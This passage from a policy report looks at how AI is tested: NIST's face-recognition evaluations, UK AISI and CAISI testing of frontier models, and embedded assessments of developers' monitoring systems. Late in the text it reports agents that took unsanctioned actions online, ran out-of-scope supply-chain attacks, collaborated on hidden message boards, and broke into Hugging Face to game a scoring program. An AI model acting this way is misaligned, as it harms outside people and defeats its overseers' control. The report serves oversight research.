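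An expert might also have questioned the ARC-AGI-3 harness after reading its settings. But ARC Prize had chosen a generic harness to make comparisons fair, which is a reasonable defence. Only a second set of runs could show whether that choice lowered the model's score by two points or eighty, and a witness has no mandate to demand one. With the coding problems, even an expert with that mandate would hardly have known what to ask for.

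Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. A government witness who saw "the model cannot reach the internet" on a list of assumptions would have had a reason to check it, and one who read that the harness brought out the model's full ability could have asked for evidence. The proposal would have helped less with SWE-bench Verified. In 2024 OpenAI could have declared that the problems were sound and cited three expert reviews of each, and most regulators would reasonably have accepted that.

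Barnett and Thiergart also want AI development to stop when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They believe many of these assumptions cannot be justified well today, so a government that applied their rule strictly would halt much of the work on frontier models. A government unwilling to do that could still require developers to list their assumptions, and use the list to decide which tests to repeat with a different harness, scoring rule or set of tasks.

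## Government tests of face recognition at NIST

Testers can settle the harness, the tasks and the scoring rule much more easily when the software does only one thing. Face recognition software compares photographs to judge whether they show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that also has a role in testing frontier models, has tested such software since 1999. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own machines with photographs the developers never see and publishes the scores under the developers' names. This is independent government testing, though developers take part voluntarily.

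Until May 2024, NIST called the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test. It has since split the work into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which covers identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, which covers other questions, such as how old a person looks.

### Two tasks and two kinds of error

In one-to-one verification, the software compares two photographs, such as one taken of a traveller at a passport gate and the one in the traveller's passport. In one-to-many identification, it searches a database for the person in a photograph.

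The software turns each photograph into a template, a set of data that represents the face, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score. The operator of the system chooses a threshold and treats any score at or above it as a match. This can go wrong in two ways:

- A **false match** occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold. The false match rate is the share of all comparisons between different people that end this way.
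- A **false non-match** occurs when two photographs of the same person score below the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of all same-person comparisons that end this way.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a vendor could make either rate look good by letting the other get worse. NIST therefore fixes one rate and compares vendors on the other. *Face Recognition*, a set of June 2026 slides by the NIST scientist who leads the programme, plots false non-matches at the threshold where one in a million comparisons between different people gives a false match (Grother, 2026).

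### From submission to published score

A developer first signs NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021). The agreement rules out anonymous entries and lets NIST publish all results with the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST has received the software, so it cannot hide a bad score by withdrawing.

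The developer then packages its software to fit a standard interface. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) sets out the interface for one-to-one tests. One function must turn photographs into a template, and another must turn two templates into a score. On one processor core, the median time must be no more than 1.5 seconds to create a template and 0.1 milliseconds to compare two. NIST calls these functions from its own program, which is the same for every developer. NIST receives compiled code that it can run but not easily read, which protects trade secrets but prevents NIST from inspecting how the software works.

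NIST next checks that the software gives the same output on its machines as on the developer's. If the outputs match, NIST measures the speed, runs the full test, and writes and publishes the report.

Several rules make it harder to cheat. The photographs come from collections that developers have not seen, including visa photographs, mugshots, webcam images and selfies, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). NIST supplies no training images and forbids the software to learn from the test photographs. The software must always give the same output for the same input, whatever it has processed before. *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) announced tests to detect violations of this rule. The software must also not contact a server. If NIST detects an attempt to do so, it stops all of the organisation's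 tests, deletes its reports and may disclose the violation.

Developers may submit new software only once every four months. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, explain that this limits both NIST's computing costs and how fast developers can tune their software to the test data. Hiding the test photographs would not prevent such tuning by itself, because a developer that could submit a new version every day could keep whichever changes raised its score and gradually fit its software to photographs it had never seen.

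NIST publishes poor results as well as good ones. An Entrust algorithm ranked 178th in one category of the January 2026 results, and its predecessor had ranked 289th, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

### The 2019 study of demographic differences

By 2019, critics were accusing face recognition of bias by race and sex. They often cited two studies that had found poor accuracy on black women, but those studies tested software that guessed a person's sex, not software that recognised individuals. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured differences by race and sex in recognition itself. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures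 taken at border crossings.

The researchers used the same threshold for everyone, as most real systems do. Many academic studies had instead compared groups at equal false match rates, which hides any difference in those rates.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the high-quality application portraits, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had 2 to 5 times as many false matches as men in one-to-one tests, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

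Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training affect these rates, though Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes. They detected no difference in false matches between demographic groups for some one-to-many algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, so large differences were avoidable.

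The study depended on photographs that few vendors could have collected themselves. A vendor with few pictures of West African faces could have tested its product honestly and still missed the problem.

### Vendors' figures and the industry's reply

The study measured differences between groups and did not audit advertising, so it is weak evidence on whether vendors had exaggerated. It does show that a buyer can learn little from a single accuracy figure. In his 2026 slides, Grother gives results for an Innovatrics algorithm with the threshold set for an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland, 1 in 3,700 for two born in India and 1 in 1,550 for two born in Ghana, which is more than 20 times the overall rate.

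The slides also cite Apple's claim of about one false match in a million for Face ID, the system that unlocks its phones. Apple warns that the risk is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* points out that NIST's programme does not cover software that uses three-dimensional images, so NIST's results cannot confirm or refute Apple's figure.

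The industry replied to the 2019 study that error rates can differ by a large ratio and still be low. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm that falsely matched black women ten times as often as white men, but in only 0.1 per cent of comparisons. That is a fair point about a door lock, where an impostor has one face to match, but a much weaker one about a search. If software compares a black woman's photograph with those of 10,000 other black women, a rate of 0.1 per cent gives about ten false matches. A similar search for a white man would give about one. Some one-to-many software does not make separate comparisons like this, which may be how certain developers avoided the problem.

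### Results in 2025 and 2026

NIST paused its face tests in August 2025 for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, and was publishing results again by January 2026. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top performance in the latest one-to-many test. The company claimed first place in every mugshot category, including searches of a database of 12 million people, and over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). Companies naturally publicise the categories they won, but buyers and rivals can check the claims against NIST's published results.

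Face recognition has improved greatly. Grother shows two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but two from 2024 and 2025 did so easily. Very poor photographs, long gaps between pictures, children's faces and injuries still cause errors. Software also confuses twins. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2 per cent of American births in 2022.

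### What a good score leaves open

The software that NIST tests may differ from the product on sale. Under the agreement, developers submit a stable version that meets the test plan, but they do not have to sell it or use it anywhere. The Security Industry Association defends the industry by pointing out that weak prototypes in NIST's results may never reach customers. But a vendor could also submit its best version and sell an older one. NIST's rules allow such a difference, whereas Daihatsu had to hide one in its crash tests. A buyer could reduce the risk by requiring the exact version that NIST tested, then running sample photographs through the delivered product to check that its output was identical to the tested version's.

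The conditions of use may also differ from those of the test. Grother and colleagues used no images from the internet or surveillance video in the 2019 study, and they advised owners of face recognition systems to test the software they use, with their own images. Workshop participants broadly agreed that performance in new uses was highly uncertain, according to a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2020).

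The people who use face recognition software also make errors. In a criminal investigation, police may set the threshold to zero, so that the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50. An officer then chooses among them, and NIST's accuracy figures do not cover that choice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Better software might have kept her off the list of candidates, but the officers could have ruled her out by watching the video.

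NIST cannot ban a product, and it has no pass mark for demographic differences. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a difference was tolerable in any use of biometrics. The scores matter because customers care about them. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* reports that a NIST evaluation is expected or required for many public and private contracts. Federal regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, but only after the system had led staff to confront innocent customers.

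Public rankings also influence what developers work on. NIST had given developers figures on demographic differences since 2017, but in 2019 Grother and colleagues acknowledged that developers' main incentive was still to reduce false non-matches overall. They planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates across groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now publishes, for each named one-to-one algorithm, the false match rates of the best and worst groups and the ratio between them, though a vendor with a large ratio can still rank first on overall accuracy.

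### Why general-purpose models are harder to test this way

All one-to-one face recognition software takes photographs as input and returns a number, so NIST could write a single interface for all developers to use. A general-purpose model has no single task, so no one interface or set of questions could cover everything it does.

NIST also has government records of who is in each photograph. The records contain some mistakes, and Grother notes that a few apparent false matches come from one person appearing under two identities. But unlike some tests of general-purpose models, NIST's tests do not need an expert to judge each answer.

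Face recognition software takes little computing power to run. At one second per photograph, an algorithm could process all 18.27 million images from the 2019 study in about 211 days on one processor core, or in roughly a day on 200 cores. By contrast, each attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack could use 100 million tokens, and results varied between attempts.

Face recognition software runs on ordinary processors, so a developer can give NIST a working copy, and NIST can isolate it from outside networks. If a frontier model stays on its developer's computers during a test, the secret test questions have to pass through those computers. A hacking test also needs a network for the model to attack, which is harder to isolate, as Irregular's exercises showed.

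Developers' incentives are the largest difference between NIST's face recognition tests and tests of dangerous AI skills. A face recognition vendor wants a high score, so it sends NIST its best software, already set up to perform as well as possible. NIST mainly has to guard against inflated scores, and hidden photographs and limits on submissions do that well. In a test of dangerous skills, a low score suits the developer, and hidden questions don't help testers bring out a model's full ability. NIST's method should transfer better to tests of safeguards, because there the developer wants the model to refuse as many harmful requests as possible. A government could keep the requests secret, limit how often a developer may resubmit, and publish the refusal rates with developers' names.

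## Government testing of frontier models in Britain and the United States

UK AISI and CAISI test many models before release because frontier developers have agreed to it, even though the developers have little to gain from a government finding that a model is good at hacking.

### Testing by agreement

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023. The institute routinely tests advanced models on a voluntary basis before their release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It has also announced two wider agreements, a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers tests of dangerous skills and of safeguards.

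In the United States, NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI, a centre within NIST, does the testing. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, when the Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025, it told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified tests for risks such as hacking, biological attacks and chemical weapons. Its remit also includes foreign models.

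The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Later that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking.

### How much of the model, and for how long

An agreement to share a model can mean many things. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time. They divide access to the model into three levels:

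- With **black-box** access, testers send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes together with its written reasoning. The developer may supply a version that does not refuse harmful requests.
- With **grey-box** access, testers also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.
- With **white-box** access, testers can examine all of the model's internal workings and train it further.

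Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for much more capable models, and white-box access when a release decision depends on the result. Testers who must wait for the public release are worse off than those with any of these types of access. The safeguards applied to ordinary users can hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent testers from running enough attempts.

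Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or a way past the safeguards, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, would probably deal with these problems. They have less evidence that such methods would work for a frontier model than that the methods exist.

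Time before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. UK AISI got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is short by the institute's own standards. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described three levels of testing, in which a worrying result at one level leads to the next:

1. Automated tests cover many risks quickly. They take a few days to run, and one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
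2. Standard tests take one to two weeks. Staff tune the prompts and tools to the model, invent new attacks on its safeguards and bring in some outside experts.
3. Elevated tests take several weeks. They can include studies of how much the model helps people to carry out a dangerous task.

| Time before release | Example | Tests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not give UK AISI | None |
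| Less than a week | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Automated tests, with little time for checking |
| Up to 30 days | The American order of June 2026 | Automated and standard tests, and perhaps some elevated ones |

*The last column applies UK AISI's 2024 estimates to each period.*

A short deadline most disrupts the move from one level of testing to the next. If an automated test gives a surprising result on the fourth day of a five-day window, the institute has one day for follow-up work that should take at least a week. It can continue that work after release, but the public will already have the model.

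### The tests that UK AISI owns

UK AISI has built its own hacking tests since 2023. It has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also has two simulated networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Other tests cover chemistry and biology, the ability to act without human direction, AI's influence on people, and the strength of safeguards. In 2026 the institute also attacked the systems that AI companies use internally to monitor their own models.

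The institute owns the tasks, so it can set the same ones for every company's models and repeat them on later versions. Its staff also have to read what a model did, because a final score can hide cheating and mistakes. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, said in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that a test checking only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

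Unlike the authorities that grant type approval to cars, UK AISI does not approve the models it tests. In 2024 it said that the science was too new for an outside test to certify a system as safe. It gives its results to the developer and the British government, and publishes some of them.

### Checking a company's alarming claims

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was unusual because the company emphasised how dangerous its product was. It started an initiative worth more than 100 million dollars to secure important software against such models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes how sceptics suspected exaggeration. Claiming that a model is dangerous can attract customers and investors as well as warn the public, so Anthropic's own test results could not fully settle whether it had exaggerated.

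UK AISI's results supported the claim that the model was a real advance. The model achieved a complete takeover in three of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, which no model had done before. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed at Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so UK AISI warned that the failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

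The newer checkpoint that the institute tested in May finished Cooling Tower, so it was sensible not to treat the April failure as a limit on the model's abilities.

The institute could also compare models from different developers, which Anthropic could not easily do because developers rarely give competitors their unreleased models or switch off safeguards for them. On the expert-level tasks in UK AISI's advanced set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. The success rate was 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in the first published results, and the institute reported 3 of 10 in May. The differences between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are too small to rank the two, but both were clearly ahead of the others. OpenAI thus had a model of similar skill within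 weeks of Anthropic's warning.

Sceptics used the same comparison to argue for calm, since GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. UK AISI's test cannot settle that dispute because its simulated networks had no defenders.

### A flaw that OpenAI repaired within a day

The clearest public example of a government finding that changed a product comes from the American centre. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI, as the centre was then called, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other software on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI itself could in some circumstances have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

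OpenAI had tested the product's security itself and missed this combination. The centre added people who knew both conventional hacking and attacks on AI models, and they built a working attack. A witness at OpenAI's own tests would have seen the product resist the attacks OpenAI had thought of.

In the same month, UK AISI published an account of similar voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI said that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had made changes in response.

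Repairs of this kind suit a voluntary arrangement because the developer also wants its safeguards to hold, the repairs take few resources, and nobody has to postpone a launch. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would conflict with the developer's commercial interest, and the ChatGPT Agent case does not show what a company would do then. Safeguards also remained vulnerable after the repairs of 2025. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method of bypassing the safeguards of even the best-defended models.

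### When the government's own test reached real people

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran AI agents on two of its hacking challenges with live internet access. In 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. The agents' efforts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. These figures come from the institute's technical paper, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog.

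In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack, which means reaching a target by tampering with software the target relies on. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade a maintainer of an open-source project to cooperate. The institute could not tell how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

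UK AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the unsanctioned actions, UK AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. UK AISI had also switched off the classifiers, separate programs that detect and block hacking requests. The instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. UK AISI considers this gap a possible cause of the incident.

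Irregular's exercises had reached real companies because somebody misunderstood the set-up, whereas UK AISI planned to give its agents internet access. A witness checking the run against the test plan would therefore have had no reason to object. The institute had a reason for allowing access, since an agent without tools may score too low. But measures that bring out a model's full ability also make an accident more likely and more serious.

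There had been warnings before these runs began. OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face, and in April UK AISI had itself reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (closed-off computer environments for testing) had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity despite precautions. A public body can misjudge a risk even though it has no commercial reason to cut corners on safety, and UK AISI was working with models whose safeguards it had removed.

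UK AISI handled the aftermath fairly openly. It published an incident report. On 1 October it described its security changes and the work that remained, and on 23 October it examined why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Google had kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper reported them. But UK AISI investigated itself, as Anthropic had done. Outside review would be useful for government tests for the same reasons as for company tests.

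### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated supply chain

UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks, this time in a full simulation where no real people could be harmed. It used a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

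Astra had behaved better than Sol in other results. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis by the software security company Socket, describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks that recorded 34 serious instances of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. UK AISI's test added a situation in which Astra behaved much worse. A supply-chain attack is the kind of behaviour that could affect people outside a company.

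Both results can be true, because a model may behave better on average over thousands of everyday tasks and worse when an attack offers a way to finish a difficult one. OpenAI acknowledged the general point on 9 September, a few days after release, in a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the launch. The note said that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

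The 29.2 per cent figure is more relevant to people who use Astra with fewer restrictions, including OpenAI's own staff and security specialists with special access, than to ordinary customers. It is not a forecast for ordinary customers because they get the model with its classifiers on, and few of them set it hacking challenges. The figure also comes from one kind of scenario, whose details may have made the attack unusually likely. A regulator could reasonably ask for more scenarios and for a limit on what the unrestricted version can access.

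UK AISI published its account on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released the system card. The account could inform the debate about Astra but could not delay the launch.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States created a second route for government testing when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

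1. Officials develop classified benchmarks for the hacking skills of AI models and choose a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides after consulting other officials. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model".
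3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Each step is voluntary for the developer. The order also cannot be read as letting officials require a licence or advance approval for new models. If the NSA found that a model could attack power stations, officials could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but the order would not let them force it to.

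Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so a developer that allowed the full period would be near the top of the range that Charnock and colleagues describe. The government might have even longer before the public gets the model, because the period ends when trusted partners receive it. But "up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, so a developer could allow as little as two days.

The order covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at attacking computers would not become a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service also warns that coverage will suffer if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the category too narrowly, or if the review is too short. A government store of sensitive details about many companies' models could itself attract hackers.

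Washington sometimes stops a release, although the order itself gives it no power to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the government had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model therefore has to consider what officials might do with the result under other powers. That could make it more willing to cooperate, or more careful about what it shows them.

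### A framework that nobody outside can read

Officials had until 1 August 2026 to turn the order into a working framework. They met the deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, and the White House had given no release date. No report of its publication seems to have appeared by early December.

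The companies do not have to say whether they took part, and neither they nor the government has to release any results. OpenAI's participation is known because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The public does not know what the government tested, how long it had, or what it found.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmarks themselves secret, because published hacking tasks would end up in training data and the most realistic ones might help attackers. NIST hides its face photographs to keep them out of training data, but it publishes its rules, its scoring method and each vendor's scores, so outsiders can judge whether the test is sensible without seeing the photographs. The White House could publish the same kinds of information about its framework, or at least the parts that reveal nothing about particular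 attacks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA's double role. The agency's director has authority over the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency checks either decision for errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from AI developers. The extra step would take up time in a review that lasts 30 days at most.

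Such centres would probably be good at catching technical mistakes. They would offer less protection against political pressure, because they depend on contracts with the Defense Department and other agencies that run the process.

### Losing access to a model

UK AISI's dependence on goodwill became clear in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a group of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model for testing.

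The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but wrote that UK AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including Astra, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent advances across the industry. This is a fair defence of the institute's general knowledge of what models can do, because if two companies reach similar abilities within weeks, as happened with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, testing one model gives some information about the other. The defence is weak for safeguards, because each company builds its own and a flaw in one product may not exist in another.

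A developer can also use access as a bargaining tool without refusing it. An institute that wants to test the developer's future models has a reason to word its reports gently, just as private evaluators do. UK AISI published an unflattering result about Astra, which is some evidence that it had not given in to this pressure, though outsiders cannot know which findings it chose not to publish.

### Washington's request to test first

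Anthropic may have been acting at the American government's request. According to Mint, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that Washington treated every new frontier model this way. This reasoning makes some sense, because officials have an interest in repairing any flaws a model can find in government networks before anyone else, even an ally, can use the model to look for them. British officials played down the effect. The government said that UK AISI continued to work closely with Washington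 and the companies, and said of AI risks that "no country can tackle them alone".

When time is short, the government that tests second may be unable to finish its tests. If a developer allows a week before release and the American review takes five days, British testers have two days left, too few even for their automated tests. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024.

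The Trump administration then reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story about a report in the Telegraph on 11 October. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented. If the report is right, the reversal restores the access UK AISI had before. But an informal request was enough to interrupt a British safety programme, and another could do so again. A British law requiring access would not fully solve this, because the leading developers whose models UK AISI most needs to test are American. If London and Washington made contradictory demands, an American company would probably obey Washington, and could delay its launch in Britain.

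### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI has a different problem, its closeness to the politicians above it. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that CAISSI officials were to report informally to the White House. The plan had surfaced a month earlier, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, that the administration intended to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months before.

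The office Cairncross runs has influence over the American tests, and it also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their models from British testers. If CAISSI missed a danger, a British test would be one of the few ways to find out.

A White House official told The Information that the move was made because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions about AI. Supporters add that it could bring the centre more prominence and money. A tester is of little use if its warnings never reach the president, and CAISSI's budget is small for its task. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House did not answer its specific questions, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, his name for a new AI task force, and had commissioned his council of science advisers to report on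 risks.

A testing centre can work closely with decision-makers without giving them control over its findings. It could brief the White House every week and still publish its results under its own director's name. CAISI currently lacks both safeguards: the head of NIST also acts as its director, and it has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

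There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. This is weak reassurance, because the American centre has stopped publishing and outsiders would have no published version to compare with the original. UK AISI's problems with access are at least visible, because the institute can name the model it did not get. The American centre's halt in publication is therefore probably the more serious weakness. The centre could partly correct this by publishing an annual list of the models tested, the time allowed and the broad results, without disclosing any classified tasks.

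The administration has meanwhile turned to private auditors. On 3 December 2026 its AI task force met companies that had signed September's voluntary pact, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In November, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, had asked what role government testing would have if companies were also encouraged to build up their own tests and hire outside evaluators. The White House has not said how CAISSI's work will relate to the auditors', or whether the centre will see their reports.

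## Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Testing a model that a developer hands to UK AISI or CAISI reveals little about how the developer uses it internally. AI companies now have their best models write code and run experiments in-house, often long before release. The danger depends partly on what the models can access inside the company and on whether anybody notices when they misbehave. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can best judge this through an embedded assessment, with access comparable to that of an employee doing similar work. By October 2026, evaluators had published accounts of one such assessment at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, and in November OpenAI announced a larger programme.

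### One evaluator at Anthropic for three weeks

In March 2026 METR published an account of a pilot in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The evaluator found several weaknesses that the company's own engineers had missed, but one person looking at part of the system could not show that the rest was sound. The account left out sensitive information.

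METR was also studying the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, a reader cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a bad result.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They also found new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired all those affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators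 had not checked the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions on their own.

### How the break-in at Hugging Face came to light

That exercise began one day after OpenAI discovered a much more serious failure. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

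OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. The benchmark's makers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks were like this. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it into passing them anyway. They expected the program to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI had not implemented this. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

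| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From May | OpenAI's models use unauthorised message boards during training |
| 26 June | By OpenAI's account, a model gains administrator control of an internal system for the first time |
| 8 July | The main message board appears soon after the test begins |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
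| 13–19 July | Agents compromise more of OpenAI's own systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
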